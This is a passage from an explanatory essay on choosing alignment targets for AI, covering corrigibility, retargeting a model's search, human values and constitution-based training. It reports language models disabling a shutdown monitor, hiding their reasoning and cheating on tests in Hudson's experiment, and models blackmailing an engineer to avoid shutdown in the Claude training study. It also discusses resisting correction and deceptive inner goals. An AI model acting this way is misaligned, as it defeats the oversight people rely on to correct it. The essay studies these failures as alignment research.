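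Wentworth wants a target that fails gracefully, so that people can correct a mistake and try again. Suppose each attempt at retargeting has a 20% chance of setting a wrong target. If an AI with a wrong target never lets anyone try again, the chance of disaster is 20%. If 90% of wrong targets still leave the AI open to correction, people can try again after most failures, and the overall chance of disaster falls to about 2.4%. A target near corrigibility could therefore be much safer than an equally inaccurate attempt at human values. However, the 90% is a guess, and mistakes about what counts as "itself" or "manipulation" are among those most likely to prevent a second attempt.

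### Making another goal accept correction

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different route. Instead of asking an AI to value corrigibility, he converts almost any goal into a version that accepts changes. The conversion starts by giving the AI a free way to refuse a shutdown or a change of goal. It then has no reason to spend anything on cutting wires. Next, it rewards every action as if the AI had refused, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

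R(action, refuse) = Q(action, refuse)
R(action, accept) = Q(action, refuse) + δ

Here Q is the total future value that the AI expects under its original goal. For the painting robot, with no points for shutting down and a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Converted goal |
|---|---|---|
| Paint, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Paint, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Cut the wire, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
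| Cut the wire, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now paints and accepts shutdown. It receives the reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and cares only about that immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting or altering its goal afterwards.

This also avoids the trick with the coin. Under utility indifference, the agent counted only cases where nobody pressed the button, so an arm that pressed it after tails made the remaining cases look better. Hudson's reward depends on what would happen if the agent refused to shut down. After tails, it would still be running and get nothing, so the arm gives the agent no advantage. Soares and colleagues had suggested that counterfactual reasoning like this might solve the problem.

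Getting the AI to pass corrigibility on to other agents requires an extra penalty, larger than anything the AI could gain by building an agent that resists correction. Hudson assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, and concedes that a full definition is beyond the paper's scope.

Hudson tested the method in a small grid world, where the agent had to cross a square that might trigger a shutdown. The agent behaved as intended most of the time with the converted goal, but almost never with other kinds of training, including extra rewards for accepting correction.

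Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases and tried to disguise their reasoning in 17.3%. When he replaced the goal of passing the tests with its converted version in their instructions, these figures fell to 1.0% and 0.1%. The models still cheated 92.2% of the time, as expected, since the method keeps the original goal and only leaves it open to correction. Because Hudson changed only the prompt, the models' willingness to follow instructions may explain the result as much as the structure of the goal does.

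In principle, then, a model can behave corrigibly without a concept of corrigibility. It needs to predict what would happen if it refused a change. That is a question about the world, and it is easier to check than whether the model shares Harms's idea of a flawed tool. But the developers have to define which channels count as legitimate, build a way to refuse that really is free, and choose an original goal that the model can represent. For retargeting, this makes corrigibility an addition to a target that people would still have to choose and express. As Hudson acknowledges, an AI with a badly chosen goal may also do serious damage before anyone sends a correction.

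### What language models represent

Several recent studies try to steer language models towards corrigibility by adding a direction to their activations, and at first sight their results suggest that corrigibility is a single concept. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025), when a model steered this way is asked whether it consents to a revision of its goals, its answer is yes. One version's explanation is that a revision modifies something to make it better.

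Some test questions can't distinguish a model that accepts correction from one that approves of the particular change, just as mazes with only red doors can't distinguish "door" from "red thing". *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses 2,067 questions about corrigibility, and in one of them the corrigible answer is to cooperate with whatever changes are needed "to improve the system". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction to accept new goals if they are neutral, equally beneficial or in line with what humans want. A model could agree to both because it approves of the changes, whereas Soares and colleagues were concerned with an AI that accepts correction even when it thinks its programmers are wrong.

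Other work treats corrigibility as one of several related traits. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measures it separately from the survival instinct, which covers a preference for continued operation, but calls the two closely related. *OPIUM* (2026) derives a direction for each from multiple-choice questions and reports that steering along either has strong side effects on whether the model refuses harmful requests. The corrigibility direction may therefore include something broader, such as a tendency to go along with whoever is asking. A search aimed at that tendency would obey anyone who asked, including a thief with the password.

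None of this rules out a single concept of corrigibility. *Curveball Steering* argues that steering a model along a straight line isn't always best, so a model could have a unified idea of corrigibility that a single direction captures badly. A better test would check whether the internal change that makes a model consent to revision also makes it report a broken safety measure, stop hiding its mistakes and shut down in the middle of a job. Shutdown is easy to observe. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any record of an AI agent's work into a shutdown test, and cites earlier research in which unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist being switched off. If a model agrees to be changed when it answers a questionnaire but resists shutdown during a task, the concept behind its answers is the wrong target for a search.

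## Human values as the goal

A corrigible AI would let people correct a badly chosen goal, but someone still has to give it a worthwhile one. The most ambitious choice is human values. An AI that pursued them would act well even when unsupervised and on questions nobody had anticipated. Wentworth included human values among his candidate targets in August 2022, but by December they were no longer his main one. People still disagree about whether a trained model has a concept of human values and whether anyone could make it the target of a search.

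### Categories that depend on what people care about

In *Value-laden*, Yudkowsky calls a category value-laden if an agent can't reliably find its boundary without a lot of complicated information about human goals. His example is an AI that has to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5% rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably doesn't matter, but most people would say that a 5% rise in serotonin that changes the patient's mood matters a lot. The AI can learn the size of both changes from biology, but not which one is important.

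Programmers who want an AI not to harm people might teach it what a person is from examples, without thinking to include a brain frozen in the hope of reviving its owner. By many physical measures, this brain is more like a rock than a living person, so the simplest category that fits the examples probably leaves it out. Most people would still want the AI to be careful with the brain because its owner might live again, but that reason played no part in sorting the examples.

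Yudkowsky had made a similar point about poisons in *Unnatural Categories* (2008). One poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call the first dangerous and the second fatal, although each damages one organ, because they care far more about brains than about kidneys. Yudkowsky thinks this dependence on what people care about is most extreme for the things they value for their own sake. Whether an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre gives "true happiness" depends on whether that kind of pleasure is worth having, which no experiment can settle.

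A language model learns human opinions as well as biology, so it may well predict that people would object to thawing the brain. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this. It implies that a value-laden concept takes a long description even in a vocabulary rich in physical facts, and that a few examples won't single it out. He therefore suggests replacing "harm" with a broader, simpler category. The AI would minimize *all* side effects and ask its operator about the rest. He compares this to a library of every possible book, which takes less information to describe than a library with one particular book. This is a sensible way to limit a task, but it can't supply a positive goal, because an AI that tries to change as little as possible won't set out to make anyone's life better.

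### Alignment by default

Wentworth was more hopeful in *Alignment By Default* (2020), two years before he proposed retargeting. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict everything the person did, so in a sense it would contain their values, but nobody could point to them in it. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet image networks often have a simple internal feature for trees, because a system with limited capacity can't track every molecule and has to summarise. Wentworth expected networks to summarise people in the same way. He thought humans "have values" roughly as trees have branching patterns, and that a model with a concept of branching patterns would also have a concept of human values. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

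The model must then adopt this concept as its goal. People would collect data about what they want and train the model on it, but such data always reflects how people collected it as well as what they value. Wentworth hoped the data would be too noisy for the model to learn the difference, so that it would use its existing concept of human values to explain the data.

This window could be narrow, as in the following invented example. Suppose that the labels people give depart from their real values in one case in a thousand, that another 1% of labels are simple mistakes, and that the labelling process takes 60 more bits to describe than the values do. Each case where the two disagree then gives about 6.5 bits of evidence for the labelling process. After roughly 9,200 labels, this evidence outweighs the 60 bits, and the model does better by predicting the labeller. If 20% of the labels are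 mistakes, each such case gives only 1.2 bits, and the switch comes after about 50,000 labels. But if the model already has a single short concept for "what a labeller would say", the values lose their 60-bit advantage and the window disappears. Wentworth acknowledged that the window might not exist.

Wentworth gave training a 10–20% chance of latching on to the concept, assuming the system had it, and put the whole path's chance of success at about 10%. His figures imply a 30% chance that the system lacks the concept, and a 56–63% chance that it has the concept but training never latches on to it. He expected the main failure to be deception, though not necessarily deliberate lying. If people try many systems and keep those that seem to do what they want, they select for systems that look good. Ben Pace was more worried that a trained system would secretly pursue a goal of its own and turn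 on people once it was strong enough. Wentworth replied that such inner alignment problems should arise only in a fairly narrow range of systems.

Retargeting would skip this stage, since people would set the goal directly. Wentworth already mentioned that option in 2020. He wrote that the alignment problem would be basically solved if researchers could find the concept by studying the network, but he doubted they would recognise it, because nobody knew what type of thing to look for. He later explained that the 70% was about the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about. By then he had raised it to at least 85%, but he was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. The difference matters to anyone writing a goal, because a model may have excellent concepts of health and freedom that still don't determine whether to ban smoking.

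### If human concepts do not translate

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth names the natural abstraction hypothesis as the one belief that, if he changed it, would turn most of his views on AI into Yudkowsky's. As he reads Yudkowsky, a strong AI will think in concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters.

Wentworth then worked out what would follow if human concepts had no faithful translation into such an AI's ontology, perhaps because any translation would be too long to fit in the system. Nobody could point the AI at human values or tell it to do what they mean, because it couldn't represent the meaning of their words. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would keep whatever matched its own idea of a human, and might replace people with something that took fewer resources to maintain. Interpretability would find only loose correlations that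 break down in new situations. People might still be able to make the AI corrigible, but only if corrigibility is so natural a concept that even an alien mind has it. Wentworth considers a 99% chance of doom reasonable in that world, and gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this, which implies a 10–20% risk of doom from this source alone. He calls the argument oversimplified, since he would expect a translation to exist but to be long, so that people would have to specify it very precisely.

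Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects the mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours to grow for concepts about possible actions, and to be largest for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker works. For instance, an AI may have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI has nothing like human effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky considers both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective.

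Some readers doubted that this rules out human values as a goal. One thought he could learn what an intelligent alien species values and finds easy to understand without using the machinery he uses to reflect on himself. Another argued that treating people as if they pursue goals is such an efficient way to predict them that any good predictor will represent those goals fairly explicitly. A third objected that what people choose often differs from the values they profess. The second reader answered that an AI would need concepts of both, because people's ideas about their own values influence what they do.

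These replies make a persuasive case that an AI will have some representation of human values, but they don't show that it will be short or easy to find. The reader who predicted such a representation saw no reason why the AI's own values should resemble it. Yudkowsky also suspected that his larger disagreement with Wentworth was over whether machine learning can point an AI in any intended direction at all. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and gave retargeting the search as an example of a method that might.

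### What people would want on reflection

In 2025, a reader told Wentworth that concepts like love and humour may be less natural for an AI. The reader accepted most of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but made an exception for concepts that depend on the architecture of the mind that has them, and thought consciousness was probably another. An AI can learn which jokes people have laughed at, but what people will find funny after another century of comedy depends on how brains like theirs react to jokes that nobody has told yet.

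One reader argued that an AI with the right concepts today could still extend them wrongly. People's values change as they learn more and think about ethics, and how they change seems to depend heavily on how human minds work. On this view, people would have to give an AI an indirect description of what they value unless it shared the human mind's architecture.

The best-known indirect description is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's name for roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer and better. He proposed it as a goal for a superintelligence that acts independently, but advises against using it on the first try. The reader didn't think CEV was a simple concept that a model would form without being taught, and found it hard to imagine how anyone would point a search at it even if a model had learned about it.

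The reader who expected AIs to represent human goals also thought, with less confidence, that they would represent where those goals are heading. This reader found it useful, while watching a cousin grow up, to have some idea in advance of what the cousin would come to value. Similarly, knowing the correct answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict a student's mistakes.

The analogy works well for ordinary growing up, which a model can check against many biographies, but it is weaker for CEV because nobody has ever seen a person who had finished reflecting. Another commenter pointed out that a language model would have to decide what "smarter" means for humans in situations that have mostly never arisen. Different choices could lead to different values. After enough reflection, someone who eats meat and hates cruelty might give up meat, or might conclude that animals matter less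 than people do. "What this person would want on reflection" then has two possible answers, and a search set to pursue it would act on one that nobody chose.

### No single place to write a value

A second reader of Wentworth's 2025 update went further and said that retargeting a search to human values "sounds nonsensical". In this reader's view, values run through a whole mind as habits, drives, principles and ways of settling conflicts between them, and each of these has meaning only within that mind. The reader guessed that giving a mind a precise new set of values is about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch.

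To test the idea, the reader imagined editing a person so that they would become more capable, prove the Riemann hypothesis (a then-unproved statement about prime numbers), print the proof on every planet in the galaxy, and then destroy all intelligent life there, including themselves. This goal is horrible but much simpler to describe than human values. The reader considered three ways to bring it about.

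- **Changing what feels good.** An editor could make the person enjoy plans that involve number theory. The person might take up mathematics for a while, but almost certainly wouldn't commit suicide once the proof was finished.
- **Setting a short task.** People can decide to work on a problem for ten minutes without fitting it into the rest of their lives. After perhaps a century of research, an editor might be able to trigger such a decision. When the ten minutes were over, the person's old values would take charge again.
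- **Planting a promise.** An editor could give the person false memories of a solemn vow. Hardly anyone keeps promises firmly enough to sustain this against everything else they care about, and the person might discover the tampering and feel free to ignore the vow. An AI may have no machinery for promises in the first place.

The reader concluded that people have a retargetable search for short tasks, but that this doesn't mean a whole mind has a slot for its ultimate goal. An AI might also try to undo an edit once it noticed one. Wentworth told Shah that retargeting an adult human would basically work, but he expected the result to be very unlike a normal person. The two views therefore largely agree on what would happen to the old personality, and differ mainly on whether the new goal would replace it.

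The thought experiment deliberately uses an unnatural goal. The reader anticipated an objection to this and answered that it is also very unnatural for a mind's values to depend on what some other species wants. That is fair, but an AI's situation differs from the human's in some ways. Its makers can copy it, test thousands of edits and discard the failures. They can also choose to build systems with a more explicit goal, although the reader expected values and understanding to be mixed together in the first powerful ones. The small agents in the earlier experiments support the reader more than Wentworth, since the maze mouse had at least two goals and the Craftax agent had a separate set of weights for each of its goals.

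The ten-minute slot may be enough if people only want the AI to finish a task, but not if they want it to pursue human values, because that goal has to govern everything the AI does for as long as it runs.

### Byrnes's plan for human flourishing

Herd counts Steven Byrnes's method for agents with a critic as a relative of retargeting. The method adds one strong desire to a system that may have others, so it doesn't need a single slot for the goal. In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023), the AI's makers would give it a desire for human flourishing by attaching a strong positive value to its learned concept of flourishing. The plan is for AIs that learn much as a human brain does within a lifetime.

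Byrnes deliberately called the plan "mediocre." He had no strong reason to believe that it would work or that it wouldn't. He defined a good future as one much better than today's world, and certainly better than a universe full of paperclips, but he had no plan with any real chance of reaching the best possible future. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* rates the plan more highly, listing it as one of two that seem more specific and practical than the rest.

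One worry is that the AI might deceive itself into seeing flourishing everywhere. Byrnes answers that it would judge the idea of deceiving itself by its present values. For example, someone who loves the moon and hears that a supervillain plans to blow it up wouldn't choose to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. A commenter replied that humans deceive themselves all the time, and thought that enough pressure would make an AI do it too.

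Byrnes treats finding the right concept as a separate problem. He warns that the neurons people select might represent "person saying the words 'human flourishing' in a YouTube video". He once sketched what he called a lousy way to find the concept, in which the AI watches many videos and people mark each second that shows a good example of flourishing or has someone saying the phrase. Training on these marks should produce a signal linked most strongly to the right concept. But marking the spoken phrase rewards the confusion he warns about. Leaving those seconds out would help, though it wouldn't separate flourishing from what looks like flourishing on video.

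Byrnes's later doubts are about what happens after people have found the right concept. A person deciding whether a strange new situation counts as human flourishing draws on all of their moral reasoning and feeling, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. An AI would compare the situation with a pattern it had learned, without the human reactions that produced the pattern. One reader objected that current AIs already apply human moral judgement to unfamiliar cases rather well.

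*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes the resulting dilemma. If rewards keep reshaping an AI's desires, it may come to want whatever triggers the reward, including tricks its makers never intended. If the makers stop or limit the reshaping, they protect the desire for flourishing from such tricks, but they also freeze it. The AI's later behaviour depends on what it happened to want at that moment and on how it extends an old concept to new situations. Byrnes applies this dilemma to his own plan and offers no elegant solution.

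*My AGI safety research* (2025) still lists this approach as one of "two sketchy plans", but its example desires are to be subservient, to follow the law and to invent a better solar cell. The procedure is the same for each, but a solar cell's efficiency can be measured, so the AI's makers could at least check whether it had the right idea of a better one.

### Do language models already specify human values?

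Language models became good at answering moral questions sooner than many people had expected. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic, because MIRI had often described value identification as hard. He uses that term for producing a human-readable function that gives the value of any outcome, and he didn't claim that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand human values. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with a parable about a genie who is asked to get someone's mother away from a burning building and throws her out of it instead of carrying her to safety. In 2017 Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its only goal is to fill a cauldron.

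GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, usually did what a user meant in cases like these. It also told people openly which outcomes were good and which were bad, almost as well as an average person. Barnett expected its successors to be good enough at this that developers could ask them whether an outcome was good. He agreed that this wouldn't make an AI care about the answer, but he thought the problem of specifying which goal to give it was nearly solved.

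Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes them hard to get into an AI's *preferences*. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be real parts but don't address the machine's main problem. One commenter argued for Barnett's side that pointing to human values takes very few bits if a short program can "call GPT and ask it what's good". Another answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short. A third thought the telephone was a bad comparison because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking.

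A further comment suggests that a short description is less of an advantage than it seems, because as a model's picture of the world improves, it takes fewer bits to specify anything in it, including the wrong goals. If human values take 1,000 bits and some bad goal takes 960, a learning process biased towards simple goals favours the bad one by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion to one. In a better model the figures might be 100 and 60, and the odds would be the same. Retargeting avoids this problem when people set the goal by hand, but not when they use labelled examples to find the concept.

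Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, expects an AI's beliefs to be easier to get right than its preferences. He argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, since a flaw that spoils its biology will probably spoil its economics too, while being less moral needn't make it worse at either. A commenter called 1a3orn objected that training corrects whatever the trainers choose to score. If half the examples reward good conduct, bad conduct lowers the model's score as much as ignorance does. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that is trained to make diamonds but secretly wants to compute digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds now will serve that goal later, it earns the same score as an honest diamond maker, so training can't distinguish the two. 1a3orn thought Bensinger was assuming a tendency towards such goals without saying which training method would produce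 it.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives another reason for optimism. Natural selection couldn't make humans want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had that concept. AIs probably learn concepts like honesty and harmlessness early, so these are at least available to shape what they want. This is a reason to expect human concepts to influence an AI's motives, but it doesn't show which of those concepts will have the most influence.

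Barnett and his critics also used "human values" in different senses. Barnett meant roughly the judgements ordinary people give when asked, while MIRI's researchers often meant something closer to what people would endorse after long reflection. Soares said the hard part is finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough to find them. He didn't think ordinary humans could find them directly either, though careful people might do it indirectly. He also expected that if a superintelligence pursued whatever a language model's picture of a human would approve, small flaws in that picture would lead to large differences in the outcome. As a test, he suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligence should do, to see whether it would invent something like CEV.

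Barnett replied that MIRI itself had recommended starting with AIs that carry out limited tasks, which need far less than CEV. A year later he restated his main point more narrowly, saying that today's language models generally do what their users mean, so they don't fit the old fear of a machine that follows instructions too literally. He seems right about this, and Bensinger had admitted in 2023 that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected such language skills so early. But good answers show only that a model can predict or apply moral judgements where people can check them. A strong search that used those answers to score its plans could exploit the model's misjudgements, as it could with any flawed grader.

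Yudkowsky said in the same discussion, under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that he wouldn't want a language model's picture of how humans talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence anyway. He would prefer concepts such as corrigibility, low impact and "soft optimization" (pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes). He thinks these aren't in the training data, because humans don't have those values. Another participant answered that they are, because people write about them, and that corrigibility is an elaboration of "make sure you keep doing what these people say". Both could be right, since a model may know what researchers have written about low impact and still have no concept that settles the cases they never discussed.

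## Teaching a model a concept it lacks

Even if Yudkowsky is right that the training data don't contain concepts such as low impact, people might still teach a model the missing concept and then point its search at that concept. The model's existing concepts would limit the choice of goals only until someone added to them.

### Planning before understanding

In 2022 Byrnes noted that an agent like those in his plan for human flourishing may be able to plan early in its training, before it has the concept that people want it to pursue. He listed getting safely through this period as an open problem.

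Suppose people want a household robot to care about a family's wellbeing. After a month it can plan well enough to open cupboards and hide its charger, but it may need a year of watching people before it can tell a contented person from a quiet one. For the eleven months in between, its search would pursue some other goal, perhaps a full battery. If the robot works out that people intend to replace that goal, it has the same reason to stop them that the painting robot had to cut the wire.

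Byrnes thought that a good sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can't do any damage, might solve this. But the sandbox has to contain what the agent needs to learn the concept. To learn about wellbeing, it needs a lot of information about people, some of which may also reveal facts about AI developers and sandboxes. A maze is much easier to seal off, but the agent couldn't learn about wellbeing there.

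People also have to tell when the agent has learned the concept. For "contented person", they can show the agent videos and look for activations that respond to the ones showing contented people. Byrnes pointed out that this doesn't work well for the agent's own intentions, because no video shows the agent planning to mislead its developers. Corrigibility depends on concepts of this kind, so it may be one of the targets whose timing is hardest to judge.

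Language models mostly learn in a more convenient order, because they pick up many human concepts from text before developers train them to carry out long tasks. The timing problem is therefore worse for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. But this order helps only with concepts people have written about. If no one has written about what low impact means in unusual cases, a language model will plan well long before it learns the answer.

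### Retargeting more than once

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes repeating the retargeting during training because the system might otherwise become misaligned before people retarget it. While the model lacks the right concept, they would have to aim the search at the best available substitute, such as "person who is smiling", and replace it later.

Each time people retarget the search, they may pick the wrong concept, but they can also fix an earlier mistake. If each round has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one in a hundred rounds is about 63%. A mistake in round 30 does little harm if round 31 overwrites it, but it is serious if the system can already prevent round 31. The target in place when the system becomes able to resist therefore matters most, and a substitute for a missing concept is most dangerous if the model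 learns the real concept only after that point.

Jose wants to retarget at every training step for a different reason, to refine a crude concept. In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, he suggests doing this by making the target part of the reward. The model would then need a good concept of the target to score well, and the concept should become more precise as the model becomes more capable.

Rewarding a model for pursuing the target might create a concept that ordinary training would never produce, but people would no longer set the goal directly, which is the main attraction of retargeting. They would face the same problem as in the maze with red doors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training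 favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward. A model rewarded for pursuing the target could therefore learn to pursue the reward instead.

Jose admits that his method requires people to have a good specification of the target, and that training on a weak substitute is risky. He doesn't think this makes the problem harder, because people may need such a specification to retarget the model at all. That is true if they have to teach the model the concept, because the reward that shapes it has to be right about every case the model learns from. If the model already has the concept, they need only enough labels to identify it.

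### A new word for an old ability

Researchers can also add words to a language model's vocabulary without retraining the model, a method John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). A language model has a table that turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the rest of the network processes. The researchers add a row for an invented word, use the word in ordinary sentences, and adjust only that row until the model's answers fit the concept. Nothing else changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

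Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. To teach the model that an invented word such as "blick" means "in a single sentence", they added "Give me a blick answer" to 700 questions. They paired each question with a one-sentence answer to imitate and the model's usual answer to avoid, and sampled three times to get 2,100 examples. The model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples to imitate averaged 1.2. On 100 new questions, the new word closed 98% of that gap, which means answers of about two sentences.

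They did the same for six other concepts, and the average was 92%. The words for flattery and for wrong answers both reached 103%, so the answers were slightly more extreme than the examples. The word for long answers reached only 36%.

A word is much more useful as a target if it keeps its meaning in other sentences and combines with words such as "and" and "not". The researchers tested whether the words for five of the concepts do this. The table shows how much of the gap the words closed after training on one phrasing and after longer training on sixteen phrasings, six of them negative.

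| How the prompt used the word | Trained on one phrasing | Trained on sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| In the original phrase | 101% | 94% |
| Alone, in a range of phrases | 75% | 96% |
| With "not" | 76% | 89% |
| Together with another new word | 52% | 76% |
| Together with another new word, one of them negated | 80% | 76% |

The words carry over to sentences they were never trained in, though some of the test phrases were among the sixteen. A third version, which also discouraged the embeddings from growing large, raised the score for single words in a range of phrases to 105%, but the score for pairs of words fell back to 54%. A word that loses about half its effect next to another word isn't reliable enough for a goal like "biped and not feathered".

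It is harder to say what the words mean to the model. When asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma described responses that were cut short, incoherent or made of random characters. Hewitt and colleagues had a stronger model turn such descriptions into an instruction and gave Gemma that instead of the word. The answers closed 127% of the gap, scoring as more wrong than the examples. But a string of random characters isn't false in the way that "Paris is in Spain" is. The word may mean something closer to "useless" to Gemma, and a score for wrongness would hardly distinguish the two meanings.

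The model's own synonyms can be just as misleading. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the one-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, fell from 37 to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief". Two models can evidently share a meaning for a word that people don't, so people can't check a target just by reading its name.

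Most of these experiments taught the model a new word for a concept it already had. Because the network is frozen, the new word can only bring out something the network could already do. The examples came from a strong language model that the researchers had asked, in plain English, to be as concise as possible or to flatter the user, so the researchers and that model already had the concepts too.

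One of the words comes closer to adding a new concept. It stands for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model, a property that people have no word for and can't easily judge. After training, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property when the prompt used the word, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. People can therefore teach a word for something they can't describe, as long as a program can sort the examples. But 63% of the answers were also short, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect the word got part of its meaning from short answers that happened to be probable. They don't think it simply means "short", because requests for probable answers with many numbers rarely produced short ones.

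The new word also works only as part of an instruction. It can help people express what they want to a model that already follows instructions, but it doesn't set the goal of a search inside the model.

### A written constitution

Anthropic takes the opposite approach and changes the whole model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. The document doesn't define its most important words, such as "good" and "ethical", but uses them in their ordinary senses. This makes the target easy to name, since the model has been trained on millions of sentences containing the word "good", but it relies on the boundary the model has already learned. The constitution also gives a great deal of detail about how Claude should act, and the company has to get the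 model to adopt all of it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to teach a model a concept it lacks. They measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where, for example, it could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but when the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

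Training worked even better with examples in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the model misbehaved 19% of the time. The researchers had also tried selecting examples with an automatic grader, which did worse than checking that the AI had behaved well. They think the grader had a poor concept of good behaviour in such dilemmas.

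They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, which suggests they had done more than memorise it.

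But a model can learn what Claude is like without fully becoming like that. After this training, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and even Claude Opus 4.5 still did so. In one of the dilemmas, Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Here too, teaching a model a concept is easier than getting it to pursue that concept.

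Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, and they don't treat Opus 4.5's score of zero on these dilemmas as a guarantee. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the near-copies of the test also failed to improve the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues show that some lessons carry over to quite different situations, while Lindsey emphasizes that many don't. Lindsey's point matters more when choosing a target for a strong search, because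 the search will look for plans in situations that no lesson covered.

Researchers changed Claude's weights through training and judged the result by how it behaved and what it reported about itself. None of this is retargeting, because nobody found a search process inside Claude or set what it searches for. The training may have changed Claude's goals, its idea of what an AI like Claude does, or only its habits in certain kinds of conversation.

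### How far a lesson reaches

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) gives a mathematical model of why some lessons carry over to situations outside training. A trainer chooses some situations and prescribes what the agent should do in them. The agent follows its training in those situations and acts on its own preferences in all others. Training shifts these preferences to a compromise between what the agent used to want and what it has been made to do.

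A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose an assistant's answers are too flattering by 1 unit in every situation, and its trainers can prescribe its answers in half of them. The assistant has a single level of flattery for all the other situations, and it gives its old habit and its training equal weight. If the trainers prescribe answers at level a, where 0 is ideal, the assistant ends up at (1 + a)/2 elsewhere. The average squared error is

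½a² + ½((1 + a)/2)²

If the trainers prescribe ideal answers, the assistant is still at 0.5 elsewhere, and the error is 0.125. The best choice is a = −0.2, which is slightly too blunt but moves the assistant to 0.4 elsewhere and reduces the error to 0.1. Gao and Wolitzky find that the best training generally overcorrects in this way.

This works only because the assistant has one level of flattery for all the other situations. If it could have a separate level for each one, the lessons would change nothing outside the situations they cover, and the trainers should prescribe the ideal answer. Gao and Wolitzky also find that an agent whose preferences change easily is better for the trainer if the trainer knows which preferences the agent could end up with and the right ones are among them. Otherwise, flexibility can do harm. Lessons can move an agent only towards something it is able to want,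 and people who teach it a missing concept usually don't know whether it can learn the right version.

### Who writes the lessons

Before the search can pursue a concept the model lacks, someone has to produce the examples, reward, answer-sorting program or written definition that teaches it. In the flattery experiment, the researchers chose the goal before any training began, when they wrote the sentence asking for as much flattery as possible. In Jose's method, people choose the goal by choosing the reward. Anthropic sets much of the goal in its constitution and leaves the rest to the ordinary meaning of "good".

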